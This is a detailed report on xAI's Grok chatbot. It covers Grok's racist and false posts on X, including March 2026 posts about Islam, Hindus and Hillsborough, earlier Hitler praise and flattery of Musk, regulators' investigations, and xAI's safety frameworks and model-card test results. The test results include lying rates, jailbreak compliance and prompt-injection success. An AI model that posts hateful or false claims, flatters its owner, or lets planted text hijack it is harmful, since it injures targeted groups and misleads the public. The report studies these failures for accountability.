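The public evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. It rules out only a ban that covered religious hatred and worked reliably. xAI seems somewhat more likely to have had no filter or a narrow one than to have removed or suspended a broad one, because nobody outside the company has seen a broad filter at work. xAI's records could probably settle the question, since they should show whether a check ran on each of the March replies and what result it gave. X told Parliament that engineers were investigating.

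### Text safeguards since March 2026

Neither company is known to have announced a new text safeguard after the March posts. Sky observed that some requests for "vulgar" comments went unanswered, which may point to a block on that word, but nobody has confirmed it. Fernández listed refusals, instructions and filters in his April letter, but he did not date them or present any of them as a response to the racist posts. xAI's April model card for Grok 4.20 describes refusal training, but that model came out before the posts, so the training was not a response to them.

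xAI has released several models since March, and they may well refuse more of these requests. No published test shows whether @grok would now write the same posts about Islam, Hinduism or Hillsborough. The only remedy X has confirmed is that it "actioned" the posts, which at best removes abuse after people have seen it.

| Episode | Stated cause | Remedy | What the remedy covered | Next failure |
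|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | An employee acted without approval | xAI reversed the change | That one instruction | "White genocide" replies in May, after another unapproved change |
| May 2025: "white genocide" replies | An unauthorized change to the prompt | Review of prompt changes, published prompts, round-the-clock monitoring | Employees' edits to the prompt, and outsiders' ability to read it | Posts praising Hitler in July, after a software update restored old instructions |
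| 8 July 2025: posts praising Hitler | Old instructions (xAI); too much compliance with users (Musk) | xAI switched the bot off, deleted the old code, promised to ban hate speech before posting, and dropped the "politically incorrect" line for a week | The restored instructions; the scope of the ban is unknown | Auschwitz reply in November; abuse of religions in March 2026 |
| July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Musk's views | The model tried to align itself with the company | Instruction to answer independently | Musk's and xAI's stated beliefs | Flattery of Musk in November |
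| November 2025: Auschwitz reply and flattery of Musk | None given for the first; "adversarial prompting" for the second | No general remedy known; many of the flattering replies disappeared | Individual posts | Racist and offensive posts in March 2026 |
| Winter 2025–26: sexualized images | No technical cause given; X and Musk warned users | Paywall on 9 January, ban on revealing edits of real people on 14 January, wider paywall by 19 March | Mainly @grok's public replies, then access to the site and app | More images on X in February and March; reports of new and hosted images in June |
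| March 2026: racist and offensive posts | None published | X "actioned" posts; possible block on the word "vulgar" | Individual posts, and perhaps one word | No later wave of similar posts is known |

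## What have regulators and courts done, and do their powers reach racist text?

Regulators in the UK and the EU can act against X over racist text that Grok posts there, but mainly when the text is illegal. Much of the March 2026 abuse may have been lawful. The regulators' main investigations of Grok began with the sexualized images of winter 2025–26. By early December 2026, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission was known to have ruled that X had broken the law over those images.

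### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), names X's Irish subsidiary as the provider of the social network. Being based abroad does not exempt a company from the Online Safety Act. In a letter to Ofcom, the campaign group Good Law Project argued that the Act applies to X because of its links with the UK, where X had an estimated 22.1 million users.

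Ofcom is investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep people from seeing it, and removed it quickly after learning of it. Because these duties concern X's systems, neither a single illegal reply from @grok nor its deletion would prove whether X had complied with the Online Safety Act.

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. First, however, it must gather evidence, publish a provisional decision and let X respond.

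Three weeks into the case, Ofcom had not reached the provisional stage. It confirmed in a reply to a member of the public, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that it had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. It refused to release its January correspondence with X because the law bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business without that business's consent. X doesn't have to send Ofcom its illegal-content risk assessment unless Ofcom formally asks for it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether X had considered Grok in that assessment before the scandal.

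### Why Ofcom could not investigate xAI over the images

xAI trains Grok, and X publishes what @grok writes. Ofcom could investigate only X over the illegal images, because of the way Parliament had defined the services that the Act covers.

Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search several websites or databases to answer them, and can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover all of the chatbot's output. An image made without searching the internet is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if users can share it with each other on the service.

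If someone used Grok's own app to undress a woman in a photo and kept the result private, Ofcom could not investigate how xAI's service had created the illegal image. If @grok posted the same image under the woman's photo on X, X's duties applied because other users could see it.

The same division applies to text. However, the Act covers material that people encounter in or through search results, and Grok often searches the web before it answers. Some racist text in a private Grok conversation might therefore count as search content, but only if Grok searched the web before writing it.

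Ofcom wrote that it was not investigating xAI "at this time", and it was still considering a case about whether xAI kept children away from pornography. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, goes too far in summarizing this position as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. By October, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, Musk's company had blocked people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography in the Grok app. Users could get around this with a VPN, which hides their location.

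Ofcom can hold X responsible for posts on the platform, but the people who train Grok and can change it work for xAI, which complicates efforts to prevent a repeat. Ofcom can still require X to reduce the risk, and X could refuse to carry the Grok account.

### An audit during the March posts

On 17 February, Ofcom gave notice that its researchers would study X, and Grok on X, in February and March as part of the investigation that had begun in January. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which the regulator keeps updating, they would use accounts and devices managed by Ofcom, record what they saw and have as little contact with users as possible.

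The craze for "vulgar" posts came in the middle of this period. Ofcom's researchers may have seen it, or missed it because they were testing image requests. Ofcom is not known to have published their results.

Particle News' *X investigates Grok after offensive posts on Hillsborough and Munich*, a summary of other outlets' reports, states that Ofcom confirmed it knew about the posts and stressed that platforms have duties to reduce illegal content. Ofcom did not announce a separate investigation into the posts. It can look into a platform's handling of hatred without opening a new case, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean it judged the posts lawful.

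### X's commitments on illegal hatred

Ofcom's main action on hateful text since March has concerned how X handles reported posts. In December 2025, the regulator began checking how the biggest social media companies deal with reports of illegal hate and terrorist content. Organizations including the Antisemitism Policy Trust and Tell MAMA, which monitors anti-Muslim hatred, supplied examples.

On 15 May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted public commitments from X. When people use X's dedicated UK tool to report suspected illegal hatred or terrorist material, X will review the reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Both targets apply over three-month periods, and X will send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year.

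X also agreed to consult experts about its reporting systems, because some organizations had been unsure whether X had received their reports. It promised to block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it found that banned terrorist organizations ran them.

Figueiredo (2026), in *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*, reported that Ofcom had confirmed these commitments were separate from the Grok investigation. The commitments could still help with a racist reply from @grok, since X's rules apply to that account too. But someone would have to report the reply first, and a review within 24 hours would leave people plenty of time to take screenshots.

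X could also meet both review targets without removing any posts, by promptly deciding that every reported post was lawful. Danny Stone of the Antisemitism Policy Trust called the commitments a good start but said that X was "failing in so many regards to tackle open racism". Iman Atta of Tell MAMA cautiously welcomed them and promised to monitor the results.

Within days, PoliticsHome's *X Accused Of Failing To Remove Racist Abuse Despite New Ofcom Commitments* (2026) reported that dozens of racist posts about public figures from ethnic minorities had stayed online for more than 48 hours after people reported them. This doesn't prove that X missed its targets, because it had three months to meet them, up to 15% of its reviews could take longer than 48 hours, and it may have reviewed these posts and left them up.

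X's first quarterly report, which Ofcom discussed on 14 October, showed the same gap between review and removal. X had met both targets, and Ofcom planned to verify the figures with its own tests. But according to Punto Informatico, Ofcom doubted that X's tools for removing illegal hatred and terrorist content worked well, because material seemed to reappear after X removed it. Ofcom had also received mixed reports about whether X was continuing to work with outside experts.

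Chatbots make it harder to keep deleted material from reappearing. A filter can detect an exact copy of a deleted post, but Grok can word the same insult differently every time someone asks.

### A narrower investigation

Ofcom also narrowed its investigation of X on 14 October. It had found that accounts without age verification could reach some pornography on X under specific conditions. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content. It made no findings on those duties and may return to them. Ofcom wrote that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

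The case now concerns illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints about it. Ofcom's published account still focuses on intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but a decision could matter for racist text because X's assessment of illegal content must also cover hatred. If Ofcom found that X had put Grok into public conversations without assessing what it might post, that failure would extend beyond images. The case page was still marked "Open" in October, and Ofcom aimed to publish another update by the end of the year.

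Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, defended the pace of the regulator's work before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October. He counted X among the "good early examples" of companies that had changed their behaviour. He said such cases were often hard to figure out, and that Ofcom had not known what Grok did with nudification until it investigated.

That week Ofcom was also in court against Meta, TikTok and X. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reported that X had called Ofcom's demands "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator. The dispute is not known to concern Grok specifically. But Ofcom relies on its power to demand information in every investigation, so if it loses, that could affect how it gathers evidence about chatbots.

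In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety also said that the regulator's emergency powers are hard to use (Griffiths, 2026). To get a court order restricting a site, Ofcom must generally show that a breach is continuing, and even an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. He suggested a lower threshold for urgent cases and a new power to make a company take interim action.

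The letter is about online services in general, but Grok's failures illustrate the difficulty. xAI switched @grok off after 16 hours in July 2025, and X restricted edits of real people nine days after Ofcom first contacted it in January 2026. By the time Ofcom had enough evidence for an order, the company could have stopped the worst of the output, but the harm would already have happened.

### Which of the March posts could be illegal?

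The UK government condemned the March posts as going against "British values and decency", which is not a legal test. The Public Order Act 1986 contains the main offences of stirring up hatred in England and Wales, and its rules for race and religion differ.

The racial hatred offence requires threatening, abusive or insulting words. The person responsible must either intend to stir up hatred or use the words in circumstances where they are likely to do so. Race here includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. The religious hatred offence requires threatening words and an intent to stir up hatred. Parliament also explicitly protected ridicule, insult and abuse of religions and their followers' beliefs or practices.

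This matters for the posts about Islam and Hinduism, which Sky called racist but did not publish. An obscene joke about a religious doctrine would probably be lawful, however offensive Muslims or Hindus found it. A threat against Muslims could be a crime if the person responsible intended to stir up hatred. Abuse of Pakistanis or Indians could fall under the wider offence of stirring up racial hatred, even if it were framed as a comment on religion.

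British courts have recognized Jews and Sikhs as ethnic groups, so abuse of either can count as racial. Muslims and Hindus as a whole don't have the same status, since each religion has followers of many ethnic origins. Readers can't tell from Sky's report whether the posts would legally count as racial abuse. A journalist can fairly call abuse "racist" when it links a religion to an ethnic group, but that doesn't settle which offence would apply.

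Grok wrote in defence of its posts that football fans are not a protected group. That is true, but some offences don't depend on what group a victim belongs to.

One such offence covers threatening or abusive words likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress to someone who sees or hears them. In 2023, a man pleaded guilty to displaying abusive writing after wearing a football shirt reading "97 Not Enough", a reference to the number of people who died in the Hillsborough disaster, to the FA Cup final. Some of Grok's posts were at least as cruel as the shirt.

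However, the offence is harder to apply to a social network than to a stadium because it has an exception for words that pass between people inside their homes, where much of the reading and writing on X takes place. Another law makes it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" message over a public network, but prosecutors set a high threshold for using it because it restricts speech. A court might convict someone over an online post about Hillsborough, depending on the exact words and who was responsible for them, but the stadium cases alone don't show that it would.

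The falsehoods are even harder to prosecute. Since 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to send a knowingly false message with intent to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. A user who asked Grok to blame Liverpool fans for Hillsborough might believe the lie or not care whether it was true. Libel law wouldn't help much either, because supporters are too large a group to sue and nobody can libel the dead. Reason (2026) reports that, at a user's request, Grok falsely accused Diogo Jota of murdering his brother, who died with him in a car crash. The accusation would have hurt the family, but they could not have sued for libel on his behalf.

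The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with content that amounts to certain existing crimes, with the strongest duties for a list of "priority" offences. These include stirring up racial or religious hatred and the offence of harassment, alarm or distress. The Act doesn't make offensive text illegal for adults, so a post can break X's rules and outrage ministers and still fall outside the platform's duties on illegal content.

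### Does a chatbot's post count as user content?

The platform duties in the Online Safety Act mostly concern material that users generate or share, so someone might argue that they don't cover @grok's posts because those are the company's own speech. The Act offers two ways to answer this argument.

The first reading is that a user can generate content with an automated tool. A person who tags @grok and asks for an obscene post about a religion has arguably used the chatbot as a tool, as they might use software to make an image. The reply would then be user content, even though it appears under Grok's name.

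The second is that a bot can itself count as a user if it interacts with users' content and the platform's provider doesn't control it. This is less certain for @grok. xAI operates the model and X is a separate legal entity, but the two have the same owner and have built the chatbot into the site. If a court decided that X controlled @grok, the account could not count as an independent user, though the first argument might still work.

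Ofcom acts as though the duties cover @grok. In February it wrote that AI-generated content counts as user-generated when users share it with each other, and it is investigating content that people made with Grok on X. The government similarly said in March that the Act covers chatbots "that enable users to share content". These are strong indications of how the authorities will apply the law, but a court could disagree.

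Criminal intent is another difficulty, because many speech crimes require it and a language model has none. For content from a bot, the Act directs a platform to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. For @grok, that could be xAI, which operates it, or the user who typed the request.

A request to make people hate Muslims would be better evidence of criminal intent than a request for a vulgar joke. Intent would be harder to infer if xAI was in control, since the company can hardly have read each reply before @grok posted it. X has to treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that all the elements of an offence are present and no good reason to think that a defence would succeed. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

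The Act could thus apply to racist text from @grok, and probably applied to any March posts that met the tests for racial or religious hatred. But nobody has published enough of the posts to show how many, if any, met those tests.

### New UK laws on chatbots in 2026

Parliament made several changes to the law in 2026, most of them because of images. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence. On 6 February, creating or requesting one also became illegal, so a user could commit a crime just by asking Grok for one. No specific offence covers asking a chatbot to write something abusive.

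On 18 March, ten days after Sky's report on the racist posts, the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the law firm RPC expected the government to oppose the measure because ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

The bill became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April. *Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that ministers can now amend the Online Safety Act to deal with "illegal AI-generated content" and AI services. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, adds that the new law created an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. The offence does not cover racist chatbots in general.

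Ministers still needed further legislation to extend the platform rules, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* points out. On 8 December the government began a seven-week consultation on how to do so. The aim was to make more chatbots protect people from illegal content, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The plans also cover image and video generators and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026).

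The proposals could bring Grok's separate site and app under rules X already has to follow. Ofcom might then be able to investigate xAI over illegal images or illegal racist text in a private conversation. The proposals would probably change little for posts like the March ones, which were public and on a platform the Act already covered. An extension limited to illegal content also would not cover a lawful but vicious joke about Munich or Islam.

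### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its Grok investigation on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two main questions. The first is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's wellbeing. The second is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing features with a critical effect on those risks.

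The announcement mentions manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material, but not racist text. However, the duty to reduce risk applies to all illegal content, and EU countries must criminalize public incitement to hatred against groups defined by race, religion or ethnic origin. Hateful replies from @grok could therefore fall under that duty.

The Digital Services Act may also reach somewhat further than the UK law, because very large platforms must consider broad risks to society, and some lawful content can contribute to those risks. The Commission could require X to show that it had considered what might happen when a chatbot answers strangers' requests in public and had taken reasonable precautions, though it couldn't use this duty to ban a particular lawful joke.

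X seems to have done little of this in its published reports. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concluded that X could not legitimately leave Grok out, because Grok was either part of X's service or a system related to it.

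Her argument is persuasive for @grok, whose replies appear within X's conversations. It is more open to dispute for Grok's own site and app, which X might argue are a different service provided by another company. The Commission will have to decide where X's service ends. If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle about @grok, X should have been assessing the chatbot's text as well as its images, and by the second half of 2025 X would have had the Hitler posts as evidence of the risk.

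As of 3 December, Vergnolle was still describing the outcome as pending. No preliminary findings in the Grok case are known. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that while the Commission's case is open, regulators in individual EU countries can't enforce the Digital Services Act over the same suspected breaches. This avoids conflicting decisions, but it also means that enforcement over those breaches has to wait for the Commission.

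Two other EU decisions about X are easy to confuse with this case. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, before the image scandal reached its height. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply with EU rules, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. The plan probably concerned violations the Commission had already established, so it is probably not a settlement over Grok.

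A separate investigation may be more relevant to racist text. Tabahriti of Reuters reported in May that the Commission was formally investigating whether X was failing to curb hate speech. That investigation could cover how X handles hateful posts from any account, including @grok, but it isn't known to have dealt with the March posts.

The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, which make people in pictures appear undressed. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026 and does not change how racist text is regulated. Vergnolle doubted that new rules were better than enforcing existing ones.

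### Blocks and complaints in other countries

Governments that blocked Grok acted faster than those that investigated it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it over the sexualized images on the weekend of 10 January 2026, and the Philippines followed within days. All three had restored access by early February, after xAI and X gave assurances about safeguards. The blocks put pressure on the companies at the height of the scandal, but they also cut off people using Grok for ordinary purposes.

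Turkey used its powers against Grok's text in July 2025. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation into Grok's insults to President Erdoğan and others, and a court ordered restrictions. The authorities blocked about 50 posts but not the whole service.

Turkish authorities could easily act against Grok's posts because insulting the president is a crime there. Their quick response is a poor model for other countries, since the same law can punish political criticism. Poland used a slower process in the same week. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report the abuse of Polish politicians to the European Commission, and argued that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to AI.

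### The French criminal investigation

France has the clearest example of a criminal investigation into something Grok wrote. Denying the Holocaust is a crime there, so Grok's claim in November 2025 that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection could be an offence without any threat or incitement. The UK has no specific law against Holocaust denial, although someone who published the same claim might be prosecuted for a grossly offensive message.

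Paris prosecutors added the Auschwitz reply to an existing investigation into X's algorithms, which they extended to sexualized images in January 2026. They searched X's Paris office on 3 February and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The suspected offences included denying crimes against humanity and complicity in spreading child sexual abuse images. X has denied wrongdoing and called the investigation political.

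By March, prosecutors also suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy over the images to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Musk joked publicly about bikini pictures, but the jokes don't establish that he planned to raise the company's value.

Intent is also at issue in the Holocaust case. Prosecutors may be able to show that the reply was false and that X published it. To convict a person or a company, they would have to connect someone's conduct to the words as well, but nobody at X or xAI is known to have written or approved them in advance.

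### Privacy investigations

Data protection authorities can reach xAI more easily than Ofcom can. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office began investigating both X and xAI on 3 February 2026, the same day Ofcom explained why it couldn't pursue xAI over the images. Ofcom said the privacy regulator would examine how the companies had developed and deployed Grok, whether they had used personal data lawfully, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

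In January, Canada's privacy commissioner extended an existing investigation of X to cover Grok's images and opened a related one into xAI. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X's European company. Since April 2025, it had been investigating X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok.

These laws suit the image scandal well, because a photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data and Grok altered it without her permission. They are much less useful against racist text, since an insult aimed at Hindus in general contains no information about any particular person. A false statement or threat about a living individual, like the posts about Will Stancil in July 2025, could raise a privacy claim. European data protection law covers only living people, so the posts about Hillsborough's victims and Diogo Jota mostly could not raise one.

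### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

American authorities have even less power over racist text. The First Amendment protects hateful speech unless it falls into a narrow exception, such as a true threat or incitement to imminent violence. The US cases have therefore concentrated on sexualized images and on whether xAI sold an unsafe product.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January 2026. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images. The letter expresses his view of the law and is not a court ruling. Further lawsuits followed in Virginia and Oregon in November 2026.

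Private plaintiffs have made more detailed accusations. Vergnolle cites one amended complaint's claim that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails", and a separate accusation that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Both remain allegations, and Grok's ability to produce such material doesn't prove the second, because a model can combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children with what it learned from adult sexual images.

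In January the writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over sexualized images of her that she said Grok had made. xAI then sued her in federal court in Texas, arguing that by using its service she had agreed to bring any dispute there.

The US cases could still help outsiders understand Grok's text failures. If a lawsuit reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, lawyers may obtain records of how xAI tests its models and who approves changes. But courts often keep such records confidential, and a settlement could end a case before anyone sees them.

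## How do xAI's safety practices compare with those of other developers?

xAI publishes the same kinds of safety documents as its main rivals, but the most recent independent review gave its practices a failing grade. Its safety policy is about catastrophes such as biological attacks, and none of its known tests measures how often @grok writes hateful posts on X.

### A safety policy about catastrophes

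Many large AI developers have a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find any. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

xAI was slow to produce its own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had joined other developers in promising to disclose what its models could do and how it assessed their risks, as Fortune (2025) recalled. The draft that xAI (2025) published the following February applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on Grok 3, which came out that month. The company promised an updated version within three months but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4, and @grok praised Hitler.

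xAI (2025) finished its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. The policy covers malicious use, in which people use Grok to do serious harm, and loss of control, in which a model escapes human direction. For malicious use, the company said it would focus on attacks that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The framework set two numerical limits for releasing a model. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted biological or chemical knowledge and lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. In MASK, testers ask a model a question in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then find out separately what it believes. They count the first answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

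The limit on lying was very loose. Grok 4.1 passed in November 2025, scoring 49% when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it did not. Grok 4 had scored 43%, so the newer model passed despite being less honest on this measure.

xAI also released a model that exceeded the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers that appeared a week after the framework, scored 71.9%. The post quotes xAI's explanation that the result was not a serious concern, because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The author treats the release as a violation. xAI could reply that its framework allowed a release whose expected benefits outweighed the risks that a test had found. But a limit with that exception stops a release only when the company wants it to.

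The version in force at the time of the March 2026 posts was dated 30 December 2025. xAI (2025) kept both limits and adopted a new California law's definition of catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. X users were already asking @grok to undress people in photos, but xAI did not mention sexualized images in the update.

Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced that version with one that has stricter procedures. The company now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It names four main areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But it removed the numerical limits. xAI says it reviews "risk tiers" for each area but doesn't say what they are.

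OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four areas and sets out risk tiers for each. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a set of capability levels to its policy (Google DeepMind, 2025) to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. Both companies now disclose more than xAI does about their risk thresholds. In August 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 had scored below its framework's safety thresholds on dangerous knowledge, but the framework it published in June contains no thresholds to compare the scores with. The company may keep them in an unpublished document.

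### Does the policy cover racist posts or sexualized images?

xAI's framework mostly does not cover racist posts. In the version that applied in March 2026, the most basic safeguard was to make models decline requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes posing "risks of severe harm to others". A request for a vulgar insult about Islam would rarely meet that standard. Its filters were for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

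The June 2026 version is slightly broader. xAI wrote that severe harms might affect "fundamental rights", and that it might assess risks beyond the four main areas, but it did not mention hateful text or sexualized images of real people. The risk that sounds closest to what @grok had done is harmful manipulation, by which xAI means large-scale harm from very persuasive models. In April, xAI had tested for this with a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and xAI concluded that the risk was low, but the game did not test how readily Grok would mock the people who died at Hillsborough.

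Safety frameworks like xAI's normally leave out hate speech because they were designed to prevent disasters. Developers usually deal with abusive text through usage rules, training and routine tests. xAI has usage rules too, so the omission doesn't show that it ignored the problem.

xAI's safety framework contains no warning about offensive output, but when SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned investors that Grok's "spicy" mode was a business risk. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes the filing's statement that such modes "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings".

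In its 2025 frameworks, xAI presented @grok's public exchanges on X as a strength because the company could watch them and respond rapidly to risks. Public replies do have this advantage, and journalists and researchers found most of the failures through them. Strictly, xAI promised this only for the risks in the framework, such as deception. But if the company was watching closely enough to catch subtle dishonesty, it should also have noticed thousands of edited photos of women in bikinis.

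### Model cards and their timing

xAI had no model card for Grok 4 when it released the model in July 2025. Fortune wrote eight days later that the company appeared to be breaking with industry standards by releasing this and earlier versions without publishing safety tests. Rivals had also been late at times. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about three weeks after the model did that spring.

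xAI now says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its most advanced models. It has done so for the main ones since Grok 4, though two of the cards came more than a month late.

| Model | Released | Date of card | Harmful requests answered | Where the model was in use, according to the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 0%, English only | Several products, including X |
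| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 7% and 5% for its two versions | Website and apps |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 0% | Website and apps, with a mention of X |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | July 2026 | 1.10% | Not yet on X |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0.93% | Not yet on X |

xAI's account of how it had tested Grok 4.20, its current model at the time, was delayed. It became public a month after X users were collecting "vulgar" posts from @grok.

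The scores in the table come from xAI's own tests and are only roughly comparable. xAI mistakenly scored only the English prompts for both Grok 4's zero and the zero in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). By Grok 4.6, xAI was using a set of requests whose intent ranged "from overt to well-hidden", which may be harder than the earlier set.

### What the refusal scores leave out

SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 on "the major policy categories" but did not list them all or give separate figures for hate speech, so the model's low overall score of 0.93% could hide a serious weakness in that category. If requests for racist abuse made up 1% of the test, Grok 4.6 could have complied with almost all of them and still achieved that score. Such requests may just as well have been a large share of the test, with the model refusing nearly every one.

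Results also depend heavily on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model answered none of the harmful requests in the company's standard test of single messages. In a separate audit, an automated tool built detailed scenarios that pressed the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios, down from 33% for Grok 4.1.

The same audit found that when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of scenarios where it acted as an agent (carrying out tasks with software tools), compared with 20% for Grok 4.1 and 16% for Grok 4. xAI called the increase a side effect of making the model better at following system prompts.

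That result is relevant to @grok, whose worst text failure followed the accidental return of old instructions. The more closely a model follows its prompt, the more its safety depends on the quality of that prompt. But the account may not have been running Grok 4.20 in March 2026.

Grok 4.20 also scored worse than Grok 4.1 on two other tests. In AgentHarm, a public test, a model is told to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment. Grok 4.20 attempted 30% of them, compared with 14% and 4% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. AgentDojo measures whether planted text can hijack a model using tools. Attacks against Grok 4.20 succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5% and 1%. Some of the increase may come from differences in how xAI ran the tests. Resistance to planted text still matters for a chatbot that reads what strangers have written above a user's question.

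xAI deserves credit for publishing these figures, because they don't flatter the company. It did the same in August 2026, when it disclosed that Grok 4.6 had complied with 3.9% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful prompts, compared with 1.5% for Grok 4.5. On xAI's own collection of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, the newer model did better, with compliance falling from 0.73% to 0.04%.

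xAI reported a clear lead over its rivals in one area, refusing requests for help with hacking. On HackerBench, the company's own test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or ambiguous requests under its normal safeguards, compared with 22.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under theirs. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company announced records on HackerBench and a biology test when it launched Grok 4.7 in September. An outside test would be stronger evidence, because a company that writes a test can train its models for the same kinds of request. But xAI evidently can build models that refuse reliably when it makes a subject a priority, and the subjects it has advertised are biology and hacking.

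### Have these tests covered @grok?

xAI's known model cards don't include tests of @grok as X users encounter it. The Grok 4.1 card comes fairly close, because xAI tested that model with its "production system prompt", the instructions the model gets in actual use. But these were probably the instructions for the website and apps, not for the @grok account. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early copy of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals and look for deceptive behavior. The evaluators covered several subjects with "a focus on catastrophic risk", so they may have spent little time on insults.

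xAI tested and released its next two models, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, before putting them on X. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* said the model would reach X "at a later date", and xAI repeated this for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.5 was mainly a tool for coding and office work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Releasing it to programmers first could give xAI time to find faults before the model began replying publicly to people on X. But this also means the card's results don't cover the model's behavior in X threads, and xAI is not known to have published another test when either model moved there.

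According to the Grok 4.6 card, the filters run on "some deployment surfaces", but xAI did not say whether those include X. The cards for Grok 4.1, 4.20 and 4.6 contain no test of edits to photos of real adults, although Grok 4.20 could use xAI's image generator on X.

A useful test of @grok would use real threads from X, the account's current instructions and filters, and requests for the sort of abuse that users asked for in March. xAI said in July 2025 that it already tested system prompts on the range of people who use X, but it has never published the results.

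### Comparisons by outsiders

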